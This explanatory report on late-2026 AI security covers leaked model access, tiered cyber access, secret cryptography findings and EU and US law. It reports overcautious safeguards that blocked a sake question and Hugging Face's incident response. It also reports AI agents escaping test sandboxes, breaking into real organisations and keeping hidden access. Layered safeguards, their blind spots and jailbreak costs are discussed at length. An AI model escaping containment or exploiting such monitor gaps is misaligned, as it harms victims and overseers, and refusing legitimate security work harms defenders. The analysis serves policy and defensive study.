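Outsiders appear to have gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg News reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online group had been using the model regularly ever since. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's online location, partly from information leaked in an earlier breach at another company.

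Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, and said it had no evidence that its own systems were affected. Bloomberg's live demonstration is still good evidence that the group had access. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) repeats Bloomberg's finding that the group did not use the model for cybersecurity purposes. The group could use the hosted model but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could still end the group's access.

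David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, thought such a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the participating companies probably had access. He also said that China must already have got in, but this was a guess based on how easily the online group had done it. Determined attackers do sometimes fail, as the criminal GTG-50020 did after trying more than a dozen times to reach an unreleased Claude model.

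Giving more defenders access to the model protects more software but also makes a leak to attackers more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each participating organisation has a 1% chance a year of letting an outsider in, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200.

Restricting access to trusted users also does not prevent accidents among them. AISI had permission to test Mythos 5, and during the test the model attacked real people and a real software project.

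### Access in late 2026

By the autumn Anthropic had largely stopped treating Mythos as a model for only a few organisations. It now offered much the same model to different users with different restrictions. George Liu explains in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that Mythos 5.1 is identical to the public Fable 5.1 except that Mythos has more permissive safeguards.

| Way of using the model | Who qualifies | What they get |
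|---|---|---|
| Fable | The public | The model, with blocks on risky cyber requests |
| Claude Security | Business customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan | A Mythos 5 scan of their own code, with suggested repairs |
| Cyber Verification Program | Security professionals who pass Anthropic's checks | Fewer blocks, in three tiers that all include Mythos 5.1 |

Anthropic moved the members of Project Glasswing into one of the three tiers, called Specialized Access, in October.

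Claude Security, which Anthropic connected to Mythos 5 in August, restricts what users can do, so Anthropic doesn't have to judge each user's intentions. A customer receives a list of flaws and proposed repairs but cannot ask Mythos to write an exploit, and a person has to approve every repair. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access. That is plausible, but a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker, so the product's safety depends on customers scanning only code they own. Anthropic also announced $35 million in credits for open-source security, including the repair work that had slowed Glasswing.

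OpenAI similarly divided access to its Astra model's abilities. In September it confirmed that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber ability and said it would soon release the model widely. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would at first reserve the model's strongest cyber abilities for trusted testers.

These arrangements give far more defenders access than Glasswing did in April. They also make safeguards more important, because a jailbreak that got past Fable's blocks could give anyone much of the ability Anthropic had withheld.

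### Restricting findings in cryptography

In the second half of 2026, the companies also had to decide what to do with dangerous discoveries their models had already made. Cryptography protects online banking and private messages with mathematical problems meant to be too hard for an attacker to solve. Someone who finds a much faster way to solve one can threaten every system that relies on it. A software maker can fix faulty code with an update, but the owners of all those systems would have to switch methods, which can take years.

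At first Anthropic published its findings. In July it described attacks that Mythos Preview had helped to find on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained that neither attack threatened a system in use. On 30 November the company published another attack, this time on some methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said it was not practical.

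The companies kept other findings secret. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) cited private disclosures by AI companies when it called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist attacks by quantum computers. The same day, the NSA and other US agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the mixed messages confused even security experts and that the price of Bitcoin plunged.

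Anthropic and OpenAI tried to calm the alarm in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They said that, while testing unreleased models, each company had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

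The government may have wanted the companies to go further. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration had asked them to pause this research, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. It was unclear whether all of them had paused. The article also said the companies had not broken the encryption in question but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that on 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause and said it was not slowing AI. The joint statement did not mention a pause, and the companies used it to defend continued testing.

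Shafi Goldwasser is a cryptographer at MIT who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, particularly when defenders need time to respond, but she opposes slowing the research itself. People trust a cryptographic method because experts have spent years trying to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would leave everyone less certain which methods are safe. She also argues that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories, and that a pause would not stop adversaries from making them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest, though her argument does not depend on it.

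The value of a pause depends largely on whether an adversary is more likely to steal such a discovery or to make it independently. A pause would mainly delay defenders if other countries' laboratories are close behind, but if they are far behind, continued research creates secrets that they could steal but could not yet discover. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses on their own, which favours Goldwasser's view, although the companies had similarly advanced models and did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses.

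Keeping these findings secret gives defenders time, as withholding Mythos Preview did, but they will probably need more of it in this case. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Many organisations with older equipment will take longer. Changing methods also cannot protect encrypted messages that an adversary has already intercepted and stored, because anyone who later learns to break the old method could still read them.

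## Refusals, classifiers and account checks put to the test

By late 2026 Anthropic was giving the public much the same model it gave vetted customers, but with stricter safeguards. The safety of the public release therefore depends on how well those safeguards work. Providers use several layers of safeguards to keep hostile users from getting harmful answers, and each layer draws on information that the others lack.

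| Layer | What it can examine | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The conversation, as the model itself understands it | A false but convincing story about the user's purpose |
| Classifiers | Each request and answer, judged separately from the model | Harm spread over several conversations |
| Reasoning monitors | The steps a model writes out before answering | Anything the model does not write down |
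| Account monitoring | Everything one account has done over weeks or months | A project divided between accounts |
| Identity checks | Who the customer is, and sometimes the employer | What the customer intends to do |

### How the layers work

In refusal training, a developer gives the model examples of requests it should and should not answer, and rewards it for responding well. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, an American non-profit that tests safeguards, described more elaborate methods in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. Anthropic has a second model score answers against written principles. OpenAI trained one model to attack another so that the second learned to resist. But the same model has to be both helpful and suspicious, and a user can argue with it, as the spies who posed as security testers did with Claude.

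A classifier only has to decide whether something is harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic improved its classifiers for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The earlier version checked requests and answers separately, and testers found that some harmful answers looked innocent to a classifier that had not seen the request. The new version reads both together. A classifier that uses very little computing power screens every exchange by reading the model's internal activity, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the new system, and none found a single method that got fully detailed answers to all eight test questions. Experts outside the test programme broke an intermediate version, but needed substantial effort and automated tools.

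If limited to one layer of defense, Gleave would choose a monitor that reads the model's reasoning as well as its answer. Even jailbroken models usually spell out in their reasoning the harmful thing they are about to do. This protection lasts only as long as models reason in words that a monitor can read.

Some harmful projects are visible only at the account level. Suppose a customer asks, in separate conversations, how a phone app can keep running in the background, record sound, and send files to a server. A dictation app does all three. A week later the customer asks how to hide the app from the phone's owner. A classifier that checks one conversation at a time is unlikely to flag the first three requests, but someone reviewing the whole account can see that the customer is probably building spyware.

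Account monitoring often works too slowly to prevent harm, and a ban may not last. Anthropic blocks customers in China, yet Gleave said that "everyone I know in China has a Claude account", because resellers supply them. Intermediaries such as OpenRouter can also hide users' identities from the provider. Gleave suggests that intermediaries attach a consistent pseudonym to each user's requests, so that the provider can recognise returning customers without learning their names.

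Gleave also suggests requiring a deposit of, say, $500 before an account can use the latest model. The three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused in February of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts would have had to deposit $12 million. They could have spent some of it on legitimate-looking requests before each account was banned, and criminals could pay with stolen cards. A deposit would also exclude many students and small organisations, but it would avoid collecting everyone's identity documents.

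### What it costs to find a jailbreak

Safeguards are hard to compare because companies usually describe them in their own terms. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks for FAR.AI against the leading models of four American companies. The attacks were attempts to get help in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

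The researchers looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in an area. Someone with a universal jailbreak can keep asking questions throughout a project without finding a new trick each time. The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations of widely available techniques and another 500 that an experienced tester had chosen. The table shows how many were universal in at least one area.

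| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among the tester's 500 | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |

Experience made a large difference against the weaker models. More than three quarters of the experienced tester's combinations worked on Grok 4.5, compared with about 6% of the random ones.

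The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about three in 1,000. FAR.AI calculated what an attacker would have to spend at that rate. Claude and GPT have the same figure because neither failed, but they may not be equally strong.

The lower prices also depend on how they are calculated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of 29 July, puts the cost of a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks with Grok 4.5 at $24, which is the total spent on the search divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The full report also estimates what an attacker would spend to find one jailbreak and confirm that it was reliable, which comes to $206. Cyberattacks were Grok's cheapest area by the first method but the most expensive of its four weak areas by the second. The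 models ranked in the same order however FAR.AI varied the calculation, so the ranking is more reliable than any single price.

Random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons in any of the four models. The tester had found ten in the older Grok 4.3 but none in Grok 4.5, which suggests that a company can fix its safeguards in an area when it concentrates on it. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that developers had started with biology, and that good safeguards take about a year to develop. Chemistry is also harder to safeguard, because many of the steps in making a chemical weapon have ordinary industrial uses. But this only partly explains the weaker chemistry safeguards, since the jailbroken models also answered questions that openly stated an intention to harm people.

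More capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies's team, which tests companies' safeguards, had broken every system it tried, but the time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

FAR.AI's test was deliberately easy. It excluded the more powerful but more expensive attacks that learn from each refusal and adapt. It used single questions and short follow-ups, not agents carrying out long tasks. The automated scoring missed about 24% of successful attacks, so the weaker models may be worse than the table suggests. On the other hand, the researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, or account for the chance that a provider would later notice the attacker and close the account. The costs include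 only payments for using the models and assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

Along with the results, FAR.AI proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must not reliably give usable help in any of the five areas in response to known or easily discovered versions of the listed techniques. At least some leading companies already use the necessary defences, so FAR.AI regards failure as a lack of investment rather than a scientific problem. It suggests governments could require the models they buy to meet the standard. However, a company might pass by blocking only the listed techniques, and FAR.AI says that passing does not make a model secure.

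### Whether refused users go elsewhere

FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so everyone's safety depends on the weakest capable models available. Several of Anthropic's cases support this. The developer who gave biologists covert access to Claude used another company's model for questions Claude would refuse, and Zhipu moved its copying to models that its staff thought had weaker safeguards. Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its Fable or Mythos models. Hostile users may have avoided the models with the strictest safeguards, but Fable had been available for only about three months when the reporting period ended, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detected.

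Sending an attacker to another model can still be worthwhile. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* acknowledges that people who keep looking for a willing model may give up, settle for something less harmful, or attract the attention of security staff. The model they end up with may also be less useful. The researcher who turned to two older Claude models for work on an animal virus got mostly routine analysis and editing.

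How many attackers give up depends on how much money and time a jailbreak takes. A charge of $58 would deter almost nobody who was seriously planning an attack. Finding a universal jailbreak for the best-protected models takes FAR.AI's specialists weeks, according to Gleave, which is beyond most lone attackers but not a state or a rich criminal gang. An attacker who uses the jailbreak heavily also risks losing it, because a provider that discovers it can retrain a classifier quickly and cheaply.

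Groups that lack technical expertise can still be persistent. Gleave cited University of Cambridge research finding that Boko Haram, a jihadist group based in Nigeria, had used language models to troubleshoot explosives and had trained members to jailbreak the models. Such a group might fail against Claude Fable 5 but succeed with Grok 4.5. Raising the safeguards on the weakest hosted models to the standard of the best would therefore probably stop more people than strengthening the best safeguards further, though those also need to improve to resist states.

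### False alarms in a billion requests

Stricter safeguards also block more innocent people, and this is a bigger problem than it appears from a classifier's error rate. In a hypothetical example, a provider receives a billion requests, 10,000 of them harmful, and its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. The classifier would flag 9,900 harmful requests and about a million innocent ones.

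| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Innocent requests | 999,990 | 998,990,010 | 999,990,000 |

About 99% of the flagged requests are innocent, because innocent requests far outnumber harmful ones. Cutting false alarms to a tenth would still leave 91% of flagged requests innocent.

Anthropic's real figures are of a similar size. Cunningham and colleagues report that the new system would refuse 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for the earlier one. In a billion requests, that would reduce refusals from 3.8 million to 500,000. If 10,000 of the billion were harmful, at least 98% of the refusals would still be of harmless requests. A refusal may be only a small nuisance to the user, but banning the account or reporting the user to the police because of one flag would be much worse.

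Account monitoring can help here. With the hypothetical classifier, an innocent customer who makes 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, but only a 0.4% chance of five or more. A provider that waited for five flags before investigating would investigate almost none of these customers, but would still notice someone who made 20 harmful requests.

Errors fall mostly on people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, such as virologists and security specialists, rather than on customers at random, as that calculation assumes. These people may be flagged every day. Some developers also block a wide range of topics around a dangerous subject to be safe. When Gleave once asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated the question as sensitive biology and passed it to a less capable model. Such mistakes do a company less harm in biology than in cyber security, because the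 ordinary programming that its customers pay for looks much like an attacker's work.

### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

Hugging Face's security team ran into this problem in July 2026, while investigating the break-in later traced to OpenAI's agents. The team first tried to analyse the attack logs with leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face said the safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

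The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. Agents using the model reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. The attack data and the credentials in it never left the company.

Hugging Face's Clément Delangue told Fortune (2026) that defenders cannot have their tools refuse to examine malicious code, or have their accounts flagged, during an attack. His company's business depends on open models, but its experience supports the point. Hugging Face did not say how long the refusals delayed its work, and it was unusually well placed to find a substitute. A hospital without suitable hardware or staff who knew how to run GLM-5.2 might have had to work more slowly.

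Hugging Face also said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. An intruder could submit the same logs to learn what the victim had noticed, or the same malicious code to improve it. A more accurate classifier would therefore solve only part of the problem, because it would still lack information about who is asking.

### Whether verified access solves the problem

Trusted-access programmes supply some of that information. TechRadar reported that OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme after the breach, giving Hugging Face fuller use of OpenAI's models for defence. If Hugging Face had joined before the breach, the analysis might have gone through.

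Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, helped write a review of the incident for heads of security. Writing for SANS, Lee argued that a process for requesting exceptions is no substitute for an open-weight model that the organisation has already tested. The intruder moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, so an approval on Monday would have been of limited use. Sending the logs to a hosted model also gives an outside company any secrets they contain. In this case, OpenAI would have received evidence of an attack by its own agents before either company knew who was responsible.

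Verified access works better for organisations that can apply in advance and have a clear need, such as security companies and hospitals' technical staff. But a verified person can still misuse the access, and a stolen account with extra permissions is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. Providers therefore still need to monitor these accounts, with rules that allow malicious code in an investigator's work but flag any scanning of strangers' networks. A sensible defender would have both verified access and a tested local model, since either may be unavailable during an attack.

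### Open-weight models

An attacker can use GLM-5.2 as freely as Hugging Face did, without any of the safeguards that run on a provider's computers. Removing the model's own refusals through further training takes some skill and computing power, and FAR.AI usually needs at least a few weeks to set up a new model for that training. But one person can do the work and publish the altered copy for others to use.

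Attackers often don't need to alter the model. Gleave said that FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to jailbreak one. A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can add its own classifiers and account checks, but customers who dislike them can move to another host.

FAR.AI has left open-weight models off its leaderboard while it works out a fair standard for them, so the ranking omits some of the easiest models for an attacker to use. The omission matters most for cyberattacks. Even if Google and SpaceXAI copied the best safeguards, a capable attacker could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused nothing in AISI's tests. Gleave expects that if every American developer adopted the best safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China.

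For these models, Gleave mainly hopes in the short term that developers will leave dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did with its open-weight gpt-oss models. This works better for biology than for hacking. Removing papers on anthrax would affect few users, but learning to write ordinary system software gives a model much of the skill required to write malware.

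## The EU AI Act and other legal controls

Most of the safeguards AI companies use against misuse are voluntary, so a company that neglects them may face no penalty. The EU's AI Act makes some of them compulsory for any company that offers a leading model in the EU, wherever the company is based. American rules are more scattered and include state laws, consumer protection law and export controls.

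### Duties for the most capable models

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Most of it regulates AI systems according to their use, but a separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", broadly those that match the most advanced models available. According to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, the risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI acting outside human control.

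Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) and Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56) — General-purpose AI models* reproduce the four main duties. A provider must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use
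- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks

These duties fall on providers, while ordinary criminal law deals with attackers. Providers of open-weight models have the same duties, because a company can place a model on the market without charging for it. However, the Act does not cover AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does little to restrain an intelligence service.

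The Act also leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply. Gardhouse and colleagues found that the Act focuses relatively little on malicious users, whereas the code requires extensive measures against misuse and theft.

### Powers and fines since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, require access to a model so that it can run its own tests, and ask a provider to reduce a risk. Under Article 93 it can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

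The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101) — Penalties* lists four grounds for a fine: breaking the rules, failing to answer a request properly, ignoring a measure the Commission has asked for, and refusing access to a model. The company must have acted intentionally or negligently. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. For smaller companies the limit is €15 million, which would be 15% of a €100 million turnover.

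Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot keep a model off the European market and that fines are the most it can impose. Article 93 allows the Commission to ask for a restriction, but the penalty for refusing is a fine, so he is largely right in practice. He added that a restriction might achieve little if people could still get the model online.

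The AI Office has few people for this work. Before the new powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

### Whether the Act covers models under test

The Commission's first hard case is the series of break-ins disclosed in summer 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Claude attacked three other organisations. All of the break-ins happened during tests, and Article 2(8) of the Act, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), exempts research, testing and development done before a model is put on the market or into service.

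Whether the Act applies therefore depends largely on which models were already available in the EU when they were tested. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, so on a literal reading the Act does not cover it. OpenAI has a weaker claim to the exemption for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells and which was also involved. It could still argue that the version it tested, with weaker refusals, was not the model it had put on the market.

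The Commission told MLex that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) similarly argues that a model can come under the Act once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system to use, even if only the developer's own staff use it. The argument is stronger for an agent that employees rely on every day than for one being tested. It is also limited geographically, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service covers a developer's own use only "in the Union".

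Article 2(6) separately exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. OpenAI's research model comes closest to this description. Apollo Research thinks the exemption excludes research aimed at developing products, which would make it hard for a commercial laboratory to rely on.

The exemption for testing has a limit: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. Under this definition, an escape is an accident during a laboratory test, even if the agent breaks into a real company. OpenAI did not intend its agents to leave the sandbox and was not using Hugging Face to gather data.

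That would be a strange result, because a company that carefully planned a trial on a real network would have more duties than one that let its agents escape by mistake. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, told MLex that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" for escaped agents. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said it would need updating if the exemption went that far.

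The Commission may do better with Article 55, which requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had this duty because both had leading models on the market. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans have suggested the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission could then focus on the companies' decisions, such as OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let a suspicious test continue, without having to settle the legal status of an escaped agent. OpenAI could reply that the duty covers only the development of models that it later sells.

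The companies may also not have had to report the incidents. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The Hugging Face break-in caused no deaths and no known lasting damage. The theft of private data might qualify as a breach of fundamental rights, since EU law treats data protection as one, but that would depend on whose data the agents took.

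Finally, the break-in at Hugging Face happened in July, just before the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The duties already applied, but a company could object to being fined for something it did before that power existed. Overall, the Commission has a reasonable case over the models that were already on sale, and a weak one over the research model that did most of the damage.

### What the Commission has done

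Foo reported on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before announcing them publicly. By early September the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies around the world, its first regulatory step under the new powers. By then another incident had become known, in which OpenAI's models had targeted a German website.

On 9 October the European Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel, a group of independent experts, to discuss incidents of lost control, according to its page about the panel. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the panel that the requests covered security, including whether companies run models in environments the models cannot escape. The requests also covered outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, according to *‘AI must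 remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over some documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported on 14 October. The Commission wanted more detail about the break-ins and asked whether any victims were based in the EU. A victim in the EU would make the case politically easier but would not remove the exemption for testing.

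On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. A formal investigation could produce the first official ruling on what the exemption covers, though opening one would not mean that either company had broken the law.

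### State laws and the Federal Trade Commission

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, avoids much of the European argument about testing because, as Apollo Research points out, it expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. These developers must also publish a plan for managing such risks that covers the security of unreleased weights, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

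California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or injury, which the Hugging Face break-in did not. A second category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The agents' message board and hidden access might fit, but OpenAI could dispute both the deception and the degree of risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while the EU's maximum for a company with annual revenue of $10 billion would be about $300 million.

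New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Its main duties are due to begin in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, a much shorter deadline than California's, and covers broadly the same routes to harm. Neither state's law applies specifically to cyber tests, and both depend heavily on what developers publish or report about themselves.

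The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, acted under existing law. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, such as promising customers more security than a company provides. This power is harder to use against a company that describes a dangerous practice honestly.

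### Limits on exporting models

The US government has also tried to control who can obtain advanced models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It was the first American export rule to cover model weights, and it exempted open weights. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, but kept the underlying legal powers.

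The government used those powers on 12 June 2026 to restrict foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The order was reportedly a response to a jailbreak that exposed the models' hacking abilities. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos. Anthropic restored international access to Fable on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

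Lawyers described this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running model, rather than shipments of chips or transfers of weights. The United States had not generally treated a foreigner's remote use of software as an export. The government had not published criteria for the decision, so other companies could not easily tell what would lead to a similar order.

Such an order can keep foreign attackers from using a hosted model, but it also keeps out foreign defenders and does not stop American attackers. A separate executive order of June 2026 created a standing process for the government to review leading models before release. This review happens earlier than export licensing, but it could still come too late if an agent escapes during testing.

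The table compares what the main measures can do about each route to harm.

| Measure | Hostile users | Theft | Open release | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers must reduce risks from use | Providers must secure models and hardware | Same duties, but no recall of downloaded copies | Disputed for models under test |
| California's law | Developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks | Plans must cover unreleased weights | Plans apply before release | Covers internal use |
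| FTC powers | Apply if a company misled customers about safeguards | Apply if it misled them about security | Little effect | Apply if it misled them about safety |
| Export orders | Exclude foreign users, hostile or not | Little effect on a thief | The withdrawn 2025 rule left out open weights | No direct effect |

### Attackers who use models from elsewhere

Critics often object that these laws burden companies that comply while attackers use other models. Attackers using ARTEX, for example, often used Chinese models. Stricter rules for European and American providers could even leave defenders worse off if those providers responded by blocking more security work.

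This objection is strong against relying on law to stop hostile users, but weak against rules on theft and testing. OpenAI's weights are no less valuable to a spy because criminals can use Kimi. The attack on Hugging Face did not involve a hostile user, so a rule that made OpenAI contain its tests properly could have protected Hugging Face even if every criminal already used a Chinese model.

The EU's rules also apply to Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe, but they may be hard to enforce against a company with little European business to lose. As Woodward and Rogoyski note, the American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s is a discouraging precedent. Knowledge of encryption spread through academic papers and free software, and the government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000.

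International coordination would make it harder to avoid the rules by using a model from another country. During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their limits on technology exports to the Soviet bloc. A similar agreement on AI would leave a large gap if it excluded China, where most of the leading open-weight models come from. China may have reasons to limit their release, particularly if attackers use them against Chinese targets. But it would be acting for its own security, and other countries could not count on those limits to protect them.

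Governments can cooperate in smaller ways without a treaty. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by the British and American institutes gave defenders in other countries early information about the model but did not stop its release.

### Checking what companies report

Regulators also depend on companies to tell them what has gone wrong. Even honest companies can miss incidents, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did at first with attacks by their own agents. The EU can fine a company for giving misleading information, but only if someone discovers that it is misleading.

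The European Commission can demand access to a model, and its scientific panel can vote by simple majority to issue an alert about a risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, such an alert allows the Commission to request documents, evaluate a model and ask for changes. But the experts must first learn of the danger, and testing a released model would reveal little about an unreleased one.

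Independent audits could fill part of this gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside experts secure access to confidential information, including training processes, internal records and interviews with staff. The auditors would check a company's claims and examine the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally. The proposal covers misuse, theft, unintended behaviour and social harms such as addiction to AI.

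It sets out four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company gives them. The second, a near-term goal for the leading companies, gives auditors more access to confidential information and relies less on the company's statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

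An audit at the second level might have led OpenAI to deal with its agents' unauthorised internet access in May or June. An auditor who read the internal reports could have asked what had become of the first warning. But a yearly audit would have been too slow to stop the attack itself. Brundage and colleagues therefore want continuous automated monitoring and fresh reviews after major changes or serious incidents, as well as periodic audits.

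In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) make a related criticism of European law, which they say was designed for human operators and software whose behaviour does not change. They call for monitoring agents in real time. That would suit the speed of these attacks better than written reports, but it would give whoever does the monitoring access to a great deal of sensitive information.

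An auditor has a reason to be lenient if the company it audits chooses and pays it. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, requiring people to wait before moving between auditors and AI companies, and creating a body to supervise the auditors. There are also too few qualified auditors, and hiring them from AI companies could compromise their independence. The EU's code of practice already provides for outside evaluations, but the European Commission has still been working out what qualifications and independence to require of the evaluators.
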